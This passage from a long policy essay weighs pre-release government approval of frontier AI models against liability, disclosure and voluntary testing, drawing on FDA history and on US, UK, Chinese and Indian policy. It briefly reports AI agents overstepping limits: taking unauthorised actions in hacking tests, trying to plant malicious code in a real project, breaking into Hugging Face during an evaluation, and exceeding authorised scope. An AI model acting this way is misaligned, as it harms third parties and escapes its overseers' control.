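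Advisory testing may leave a developer more exposed to legal blame than it appears to. A written government warning that the company ignored would help victims prove negligence in court, whereas a company whose model had been approved by an agency could cite the approval in its defence. Victims would first have to obtain the warning, however, and much of the testing is classified or confidential.

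The public has been learning less about government testing. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but it had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had reportedly stopped publishing its assessments, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, the aggregator HeadTopics' summary of a news story.

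### If a developer ignores the warning, or refuses the test

The main objection is that a developer can read a warning and release the model anyway. The Ada Lovelace Institute, whose researchers had already proposed FDA-style approval, wants regulators to have the power to examine models and possibly block those that appear unsafe. Its spokesman Strait thinks evaluations are worth the investment but must come with legislation and firm enforcement, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

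Developers have acted on advisory testing. OpenAI and Anthropic repaired what the testers found, and Anthropic rebuilt a whole system. This proves little about hard cases, however, because it was in both companies' interests to fix defects in products they wanted to sell. Publishing results also makes a warning harder to ignore, because customers, insurers and legislators can read it, but testers must be free to publish, which now looks doubtful in the United States.

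In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four private evaluators that do expect to publish: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists unfinished models, source code and training data among the things they may examine, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. This is much more access than testers get in a two-week examination before launch. But the access depends on OpenAI's permission, and these evaluators cannot stop a release either.

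A refusal to be tested may be a bigger problem than an ignored warning. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported that its agents took 19 unauthorised actions during hacking tests, 17 of them involving the previous model, Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, pointed out that a later test can still find problems, but too late for the company to change its safeguards before launch. Anthropic did not explain its decision, and there is no evidence that it was a response to the report.

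Three weeks later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release earlier that month, so the policy either allowed British tests after American ones or was not applied consistently.

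Britain could make testing a legal condition of selling a model there. As of August it had announced no such rule, although a witness told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually form part of its approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Such a law would not stop the White House from asking American companies to wait, in which case British customers would get the model later.

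## The case against requiring approval

Many opponents of approval accept government testing, including Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), he asks Congress to give CAISI more money and notes that the big developers have generally not objected to letting officials examine their models. But he opposes giving officials a veto, because he expects technical decisions to become political once a release needs permission. He was responding to Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, who had said the administration was studying an order requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release.

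### Who could afford a review

A review costs a small applicant about as much as a large one. If tests, paperwork and lost sales came to $20 million a model, OpenAI could easily absorb that, but a start-up with $40 million in the bank would use up half its money before its first sale. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this argument in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026). He does not doubt that Altman's fears were sincere in 2023, but says economists were less surprised than most to hear a market leader ask for licences. He cites the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition".

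Exempting small companies only partly answers the objection that licensing protects the leading companies. The exemption ends when a company grows large enough to challenge the leaders, which is when a new cost would protect them most. But a company that can spend $100 million on training a model can probably pay for a review. The delay may be a greater burden than the expense.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in June 2023 that licensing would concentrate the AI industry. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, on their site AI as Normal Technology, they describe the risks of relying on a handful of companies. A flaw in one model would affect thousands of applications. A job candidate rejected by one employer's software might be rejected everywhere. A few firms would also decide what millions of people can discuss with a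 chatbot.

They also doubted that a government could enforce a licence. Training Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, had taken 384 chips and 60 days, at a cost they put below $1 million. The cost of training an image-recognition program to a given standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. They estimated that a licence would work for a few years at most before too many people could afford the same capability for anyone to police them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, has warned that catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance, according to the institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*.

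Opponents can consistently claim both that licensing would restrain no one and that it would shut out competitors, if honest companies obey the law and criminals ignore it. But Falcon was far from the frontier, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a licence only for the most powerful models might be easier to enforce. Supporters of approval could value a delay of a few years if defenders used it to repair software or stockpile vaccines. Castro's point about foreign competition is harder to answer, because if a Chinese company publishes a comparable model four months after an American one is ready, an American approval rule can delay the public release of such a model by at most four months.

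### Regulating a general tool

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, wrote the most detailed criticism of the frontier AI paper of July 2023, within days of its publication. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that nobody can build a general-purpose model that is useless for harm, just as nobody can build a pen or a computer that is useless for blackmail. Howard concludes that a regulator who insists on safety can approve only a restricted service built around the model, such as ChatGPT. The public would get that service, while the company's own staff would keep the full model.

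If AI becomes as powerful as the supporters of licensing fear, Howard continues, the people with full access will have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Rivals and criminals will try to steal the model, bribe an insider or take over the company that holds it. The company can also use its best model to build the next one, which extends its lead. He thinks a licensing board that decides who gets full access could be the most powerful body in the world. He would rather have models published widely so that many people can look for dangers and defences.

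Private companies already keep their best models to themselves without any licensing law, so licensing would widen the existing gap in access. Howard's argument is strongest on open models. Anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards, so a reviewer would have to judge it as if it had none. A company that sells access through its own servers could win approval with good filters, while an equally capable open model failed. An approval rule could therefore end the open release of frontier models even if it didn't explicitly ban it.

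Howard's claim that only using a model can do harm, not developing it, has held up less well. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Howard could call that evaluation a use, but then rules on use would have to cover work inside the laboratory.

Thierer and Neil Chilson object to a new agency in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. They argue that specialised knowledge justifies an agency, but knowing how AI works does not tell an official what is dangerous in policing, medicine or music. They conclude that an agency for all of AI would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy. This is a good criticism of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, but it has less force against the American AI Security Act, under which one security agency would assess the risks of weapons and cyberattacks.

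### A switch over speech

Castro compares approval to requiring a publisher to clear books with the government, because models, unlike drugs, produce text, images and code rather than acting on the body. American law usually punishes fraud, defamation or incitement after publication and has a strong presumption against "prior restraint", a ban before publication. Even the narrow rule that former national security officials must submit their manuscripts for review has led to years of disputes over delay.

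The legal paper *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines how a licensing law might fare in court. It concludes that the First Amendment may give algorithms and their outputs some protection but does not rule out regulation. The government would also have to follow administrative law and define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A law requiring tests only for help with pathogens would presumably be easier to defend than one letting officials consider a chatbot's opinions.

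Critics worry more about the leverage that an approval requirement would give officials. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argues that when a company needs only the government's approval to start earning revenue, officials can demand concessions in return. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones might concern what a model says about the president. A deadline after which the developer may release the model, like the 60 days in the American AI Security Act, would weaken this leverage considerably.

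Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval of AI models. But Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, thinks the informal pressure behind the June shutdown of Anthropic's models may be worse than an "FDA for AI", because the FDA works under a statute, gives reasons and allows appeals. He wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do.

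### What the critics would do instead

Howard would regulate risky applications, such as AI in medicine, and require disclosure when somebody connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. Thierer and Chilson would leave most oversight to the existing regulators of cars, medicines and consumer products, several of which can order recalls, and would expand those regulators' powers where gaps remain. Thierer also favours what he calls "soft law", which Reason's *How To Restrain the A.I. Regulators* describes as a mixture of professional codes, insurance, accreditation and standards bodies.

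These rules would do little to deter somebody who wants to start an epidemic, since that is already a crime. For such cases, Howard and Castro propose defending the targets. Howard's example is a benchtop DNA printer that could make a pathogen. He says securing all these machines would be a big job, but smaller and less intrusive than controlling the world's computers. Castro would fix insecure software, which criminals were exploiting long before frontier models existed. Both measures would help whether or not Congress requires approval, and they would also protect against foreign and stolen models. But a developer can release a model before these defenses are ready.

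The critics disagree about lawsuits as an alternative to licensing. Lyons expects developers to learn from litigation which designs and uses cause injury, so that industry standards grow out of real cases. Howard would hold the user responsible, as the law does when somebody misuses an ordinary tool. In 2024 Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted a similar argument on his weblog, that only big businesses with large legal teams could make general tools if the makers had to pay for misuse. The critics make the same objection to licensing.

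### Liability against regulation

Economists have a standard way to choose between lawsuits and safety rules. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that matter: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run. The answers for frontier models depend on the harm:

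| Question | A chatbot gives bad medical advice | Someone starts a pandemic with a model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Mostly the developer | The developer knows the model, but government specialists know more about weapons |
| Could the developer pay? | Yes | No |
| Could it escape a suit? | Sometimes, since patients may not learn what went wrong | Often, since investigators may never trace the model |
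| Which system costs less to run? | Liability, because courts act only after harm | Liability, though reviewing about five frontier developers need not cost much |

Liability suits the first harm fairly well. The developer's inability to pay is probably enough alone to make it unsuitable for the second, and Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* adds that limited liability protects the shareholders' other wealth.

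Even a rich developer may take too little care if it has a good chance of escaping a suit. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of enabling a cyberattack that does $4 billion of damage, and a $20 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worth its cost because it saves the public an expected $40 million. But if victims could trace the attack and win in court only one time in four, the precaution would save the developer an expected $10 million at most, and the developer would skip it. A court could correct this by multiplying the damages by four, if it knew the odds of a successful suit.

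Lyons's argument against certification also weakens his case for litigation. He says that a drug's risks are bounded and measurable, whereas even the developer of a language model cannot predict its behaviour, so an official certificate would give a false sense of security. But a developer that cannot predict the harm also does not know which precautions to take to avoid a lawsuit. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using both systems is generally better than relying on either alone.

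*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares approval, withdrawal and liability in a mathematical model. A company pays to test a product that may be good or bad for society. If it releases the product, everyone keeps learning from its use. An ideal planner would abandon the product if the probability that it is good fell below a lower limit, release it if the probability rose to an upper limit, and keep testing in between. After release, the planner would withdraw the product if the probability fell too far. The company earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one, so without rules it would release the product at once and never withdraw it.

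The best policy depends on *e*, the benefit that a good product brings to society beyond the company's own profit:

- **If *e* is zero**, liability for the full damage is enough. The company then gains and loses exactly what society does.
- **If *e* is small**, a regulator should approve and withdraw products at the ideal limits, with liability added. Otherwise companies spend too long testing doubtful products, because they would gain from a success and not pay for a failure.
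- **If *e* is large**, companies test too little. The regulator should then approve products more readily than the ideal planner would, withdraw them less readily, and drop liability.

Henry and his co-authors find a similar pattern in practice. Lawsuits are the main check on ordinary products, aircraft face fairly lenient approval backed by liability, and drugs face strict trials but few lawsuits. If AI brings society far more than its developers earn, as the critics believe, the model implies that approval should be lenient and that liability should be lower than Lyons wants.

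However, the model assumes that a bad product does damage steadily while it is on the market, and that withdrawing it stops the damage. These assumptions fit a chatbot that gives poor advice. But withdrawing a product would not end a pandemic it had helped cause, and people can keep using copies of an open model after its developer withdraws it. The case for lenient approval is weaker where a regulator cannot correct its mistakes.

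Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxing developers for expected harm is not enough, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each one believes. Under their preferred policy, the regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial. If there is a trial, the regulator uses its results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Some models would therefore go out without a trial, but only with the regulator's permission.

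Congress would also have to decide whether approval protects a developer from lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court protected makers of approved medical devices from some state-law claims, but in 2009 it refused to do the same for drug makers. If approval of an AI model brought similar protection, a mistaken approval could leave some victims with no remedy.

### What the FDA's record shows

Supporters of approval usually begin with thalidomide, but critics dispute what the case shows. The FDA's Frances Kelsey had kept the drug off the American market, but the agency was still reviewing it when the birth defects came to light. It had not formally rejected the drug, though people often say it had. In the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* (2024), Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the FDA would probably have approved it eventually. They quote two drug researchers who believed that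 even the 1962 law would not have stopped it. According to Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Hooper and Henderson regard that law as a second and worse tragedy because it led companies to develop fewer good drugs.

On this account, thalidomide is better evidence for letting a reviewer delay a product than for requiring proof that it works. The delay also helped because patients abroad were already taking the drug, and their use produced evidence during the delay. If every government held back a frontier model, there would be no such evidence, and reviewers would have to rely on tests or a limited release.

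In the classic estimate of what the 1962 drug law cost, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman compared the money patients saved by not buying useless drugs with the benefits they lost when good drugs never appeared. He found that the losses greatly exceeded the savings, and that the law amounted to a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases. According to Econlib, 43 new drugs a year arrived in the decade before the law and 16 a year in the decade after.

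The fall is large, but a count before and after 1962 cannot show how much of it the law caused. Even without the law, companies might have become more cautious after thalidomide or run out of easier discoveries. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, which criticizes the FDA, reports that the agency's defenders dispute the size of the costs and believe protection from unsafe and useless drugs far outweighs them. An estimate like Peltzman's may also leave out the value of the knowledge that trials produce, which other doctors and companies can use.

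More recent evidence also suggests that slow approval does considerable harm. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that patients gained overall when the FDA made it easier to sell generic drugs, even though this discouraged some innovation. It also finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The vaccines still needed the FDA's permission, so this finding supports fast approval at least as much as it supports removing the approval requirement.

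Peltzman's estimate mainly concerns the requirement to prove that a drug works, because American law had already required evidence of safety since 1938. It is therefore evidence against Marcus's and Hinton's proposals, in which reviewers would weigh a model's benefits. It is weaker evidence against a review that checks only whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, since those reviewers would not need to judge how useful the model is.

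The critics' argument about delay applies to both kinds of review. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, Out of Control's 2026 sequel to the R Street essay, gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after Europe had it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The sequel cites estimates that delays to this family of drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. Officials are blamed for approving a bad drug, but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting. The sequel argues that an AI agency would face the same temptation to be too careful, and notes that models often last only 10 to 15 months before a newer one replaces them.

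However, a patient without propranolol may have had no good substitute, whereas a customer waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one. That customer loses only the new model's improvements during the delay. For most uses that loss is small over 60 days, though urgent security repairs could be an exception.

### Do developers hold back without a law?

Lyons's best evidence that AI companies restrain themselves is Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic discovered the model's hacking ability in its own tests, kept the model from general sale and gave selected companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences. No law required any of this. Hardin (2026), of the Future of Life Institute, drew the opposite lesson, that Anthropic could have released the model and simply chose not to.

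Anthropic's original decision in April to limit access was voluntary, but the government was partly responsible for the continued limits. When Anthropic wanted to let more firms into Glasswing, the White House refused and the company complied, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*.

OpenAI provided a second example in September 2026, when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was real restraint, since delaying a frontier model is expensive. But customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the attack on Hugging Face. We cannot infer from this case what a company would do with a model that perfectly obeyed its customers, including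 the dangerous ones.

In February 2026, two months before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April it did have a lead, at least in hacking, since the next best model in the British institute's network simulation was also Anthropic's. Holding Mythos Preview back was therefore consistent with the weaker policy, and it doesn't show whether a developer that was level with its rivals or behind them would hold back a dangerous model.

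The White House and several leading companies have since tried to coordinate restraint through a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. A shared promise could reduce each company's fear of falling behind if it waits, but no signatory can enforce it against another. The companies are also taking on obligations that make waiting more expensive. According to the Common Dreams article, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel.

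## Why licensing lost ground in 2024 and 2025

Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor had published their objections to licensing by July 2023, two months before Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework. Support for licensing in the Senate was then near its peak, so the arguments against it cannot by themselves explain why it faded. Congress never enacted the licence the two senators proposed. In May 2025 Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, told a hearing that he did not think anybody even on his side was proposing "European style preapproval", according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press.

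In 2023 and 2024, officials who wanted to regulate frontier models chose rules weaker than licensing. In 2025, a new administration that wanted fewer rules removed some of them.

### From licences to reports

President Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, seven weeks after the senators announced their framework. The order (AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or intended to. The companies had to describe their training plans, their security against theft and who held the models' parameters, and share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a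 model do harm. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

The reporting section of Biden's executive order did not make a company wait for a reply, so a developer could file its results one day and release its model the next. Semafor nonetheless described the rules in 2026 as "requiring safety reviews of frontier models". Biden did leave open the possibility of stricter control by asking the Homeland Security Secretary to recommend rules for models that might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

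California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and it would have banned some releases without requiring a licence. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer could not make a covered model available if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The same ban applied to using the model inside the company for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance.

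SB 1047 would have left the developer to judge the risk itself, but required it to be able to shut the model down, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Larch, the invented company with the faulty filters, thought its remaining risk acceptable, so it would have released its model on schedule. The state could then have argued that the release was illegal, whereas a disclosure law would have allowed it as long as Larch reported honestly.

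The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reports that the technology industry lobbied intensely against it because it would have set a de facto national standard. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, names OpenAI among the opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

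In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and thought California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also disliked applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wrote that any law should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, presumably meaning measurements of what models can do and how fast that is changing. He pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, which had signed its first testing agreements with developers only a month earlier.

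The point about smaller models is a weak reason for a veto. If they can be equally dangerous, the remedy is a wider law, which would have covered more companies and drawn more opposition. His demand for evidence was more reasonable, because in 2024 hardly anyone outside the developers had tested a frontier model before its release.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Three days later he issued an order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Developers no longer had to send the government their test results, although CAISI kept testing models by agreement. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also favoured deregulation.

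California and New York settled on disclosure. In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, in which the legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Unlike SB 1047, it does not ban developers from releasing a model after finding that it poses an unreasonable risk. New York's RAISE Act also relies on disclosure. In autumn 2025, even Hawley and Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing first and a plan for licensing later.

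### How Altman changed his mind

In May 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could grant a licence and "take that license away", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). A year later he still wanted a regulator, though an international one, to make sure that the most powerful systems had reasonable safety testing, which he compared with aircraft safety. But he also said on the *All-In* podcast that he was "super nervous about regulatory overreach" (Rolling Out, 2024). He preferred an agency to a detailed statute because he thought whatever lawmakers wrote down would be wrong within 12 months.

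SB 1047 partly met that worry, since a state agency could have reset the compute threshold from 2027. OpenAI opposed it anyway.

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified in Congress for the first time in two years. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described his audience as "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, asked how harmful it would be to the AI race if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman replied: "I think that would be disastrous."

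Cruz's wording partly explains that answer. He asked about a process for AI in general, whereas Altman's 2023 proposal would have applied only to future models above some level of capability. Someone could consistently support that licence and oppose what Cruz described. But Altman did not draw this distinction, and his reasons also count against his own earlier proposal. He said that if rules kept American companies from building the products people wanted, people would use better ones made elsewhere. Asked later what had gone wrong in Europe, he mentioned an OpenAI in-joke about new features that were "not available in the EU" because of the long process there before a model can be released.

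The example does not show much about government approval. The EU's AI Act does not require approval for general-purpose models, and its obligations for those models had not yet taken effect, so the delays probably came from other laws or from OpenAI's own caution.

When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that as he learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid that regulation "could go too far". He accepted external testing as a critical part of OpenAI's process. When asked whether the United States needed NIST to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

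OpenAI's interests had also changed. By 2025 more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, and a licence for more capable models might have delayed the next version. In June 2026, as OpenAI prepared to go public, Altman went to Washington to argue against approval before release and to ask for more money for the Commerce Department's testing. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) noted that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed new models. By September he was calling the government's voluntary review of GPT-6 Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He had become more comfortable with officials examining his models, but he had not returned to supporting licensing.

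### Which explanations fit the dates

Seven causes could plausibly explain the decline. A good candidate should have been present before Newsom vetoed the best-known attempt to restrict releases, and should have weakened by 2026, when licensing came back.

| Explanation | True before the veto? | Still true in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Change of government | No | The same administration changed course |
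| No demonstrated harm | Yes | Yes, but testers had found dangerous abilities |
| Developers' change of position | Partly | Yes at OpenAI, while Anthropic now wanted a power to block |
| No agreed safety test | Yes | Largely |
| Fear of entrenching incumbents | Yes | Yes |
| Rivalry with China | Yes, and more prominent in 2025 | Yes |
| Disclosure as a cheaper substitute | Yes | Available, but fewer people thought it enough |

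Congress had not enacted a licensing requirement by the end of 2026. Constant factors, such as the fear of entrenching big companies, may help explain why, but they cannot explain why interest in licensing fell and then rose again.

Licensing began losing ground before Trump returned to office. A year before the 2024 election, Biden had chosen to require reports rather than permission, and five weeks before it, a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047. Trump's return does explain why the reporting requirement ended. But on 2 June 2026 Trump also ordered agencies to build a framework for vetting models before release, according to Fortune (2026). Later that month his officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first such request to an American company before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

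Congress had also failed to pass much more modest bills. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, told the May 2025 hearing that it had approved seven bills the year before, on matters such as technical standards and scholarships, but that they had stalled at the end of the session. A Congress that could not pass these bills was unlikely to create a licensing agency. Congress did pass a bill against fake intimate images, where legislators could point to victims. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, told the same hearing that more than 20 young people had killed themselves in one year over such images and related scams.

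Nobody could point to victims of a frontier model's help with a weapon, which is a good explanation for why licensing lost ground early on. Supporters of licensing had themselves made it conditional on evidence. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that licensing was warranted only where the evidence suggested a risk of large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought that requiring licenses for the models of the day could burden developers too heavily for the risk involved. Their paper therefore gave lawmakers a reason to delay the licensing scheme it proposed.

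There had still been no catastrophe by 2026, but Platformer credits Claude Mythos Preview with changing the administration's mind, and Amodei cited the same model as his reason for moving beyond disclosure. The missing evidence was therefore about what models could do. In July 2025, the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 had warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make mitigation impossible, if capabilities jumped suddenly, as they later did with Mythos Preview, at least in hacking.

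The lack of an agreed safety test also came before the decline. Anderljung and colleagues thought that nobody yet had robust and comprehensive methods for measuring dangerous capabilities, and feared that hasty rules would lock in bad methods. In a survey they cite, 98% of 51 experts agreed that leading laboratories should test models for dangerous capabilities and assess the risks before deployment, but this does not settle which result should stop a release. Newsom's request for empirical evidence came from much the same gap. However, officials restricted releases in 2026 without an agreed test, so a determined government can act without one. The lack of a test may still explain why most of that year's bills in Congress would let officials stop a model they found dangerous, instead of requiring a developer to prove that its model was safe.

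Altman still publicly favoured a new agency in October 2023, so his later change of position cannot explain Biden's choice. Licensing also had other supporters, including Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who called for "a licensing regime" that year. Industry opposition to SB 1047 came before the veto and may well have influenced it. Newsom's veto message does not mention lobbying, but it begins by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The idea of government approval returned in 2026 even though OpenAI still opposed it. Companies probably had more influence over what became law than over what politicians were willing to discuss.

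The fear that licensing would entrench incumbents is the explanation with the least support in the record of decisions. Marcus and Altman had both raised this concern in May 2023. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations with the cost of a licence, and SB 1047 exempted small developers entirely. Yet Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models.

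Rivalry with China had come up in the 2023 hearing too, but in 2025 it became the main theme. The committee called its May hearing "Winning the AI Race", and Altman put America's lead over China at "not a huge amount of time", which made any delay look risky. Newsom's veto message does not mention China, so the rivalry explains federal policy in 2025 better than it explains the veto. By 2026 the rivalry had also become a reason for control, to keep models that could break into computer networks away from foreign rivals. The administration barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced systems, according to Semafor.

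Disclosure had been the easier choice since Biden's order. It costs a developer little, and officials do not have to decide whether a model is safe. Supporters of stricter rules could accept it as a way to gather evidence, and opponents could accept it because it did not delay anything. These advantages explain why legislators chose disclosure after deciding not to restrict releases, but not why they made that decision. SB 53 and the RAISE Act remained law in 2026, so disclosure was still available as a substitute when licensing came back.

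### What the polls can show

Public opinion is an unlikely cause. Anderljung and colleagues cite an American poll from January 2022 in which 52% supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs. In an April 2023 survey, support was 70%. The rise may be real, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two polls, but asking different questions could easily produce an 18-point difference.

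Both polls found majority support before the Senate held its first hearing on licensing. A loss of public support could explain Biden's order only if that majority had collapsed between April and October 2023. The polls were taken too early to show how support changed in 2024 and 2025. Even a stable majority might have made little difference, since a voter who likes the idea of an FDA for AI may never choose a candidate because of it, while a company facing a delay to its main product will hire lobbyists.

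Cruz told the May 2025 hearing, without citing a poll, that AI had been "a sleeper issue" in the 2024 election and that Americans wanted policies focused on innovation and adoption. He also said that SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but California's legislature had passed the bill and the governor had vetoed it.

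## Governments that have controlled releases: China, India and the United States in 2026

China already required AI companies to satisfy a regulator before offering a chatbot to the public when American legislators were settling for disclosure rules. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023, about three weeks before Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework. In March 2024, India asked companies to seek permission, but it dropped the request two weeks later. The United States passed no such rule, but in June 2026 US officials forced two Anthropic models off the market and delayed the public launch of OpenAI's next model.

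### China's filing system

The Chinese rule covers generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most chatbots. The provider must carry out a security assessment of its service and file the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, along with supporting documents such as its list of blocked keywords. That office makes its own checks before sending the file to Beijing. The rule does not cover models that a company builds or uses without offering them to the public.

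A February 2024 technical standard sets out what the company has to test. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when it samples 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse anything remotely political.

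The CAC counted 302 services that had completed the filing by the end of 2024, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Chinese companies have been able to release products under this system, but the count does not show how many applicants gave up or how many of the services run on the same few models.

China's experience shows that a government can process hundreds of services against a published pass mark. It is much less informative about catastrophic risk, because the tests mainly concern what a chatbot tells its users, and a model could pass them while being excellent at breaking into computer networks. It also supports Castro's fear that approval of AI models would become control over speech. Publishing the standard did not prevent that, since political content is the first item on the standard's list.

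### India's two-week advisory

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It gave the platforms 15 days to report what they had done to comply. The previous month, ministers had objected to an answer that Google's chatbot Gemini gave about the prime minister, Narendra Modi.

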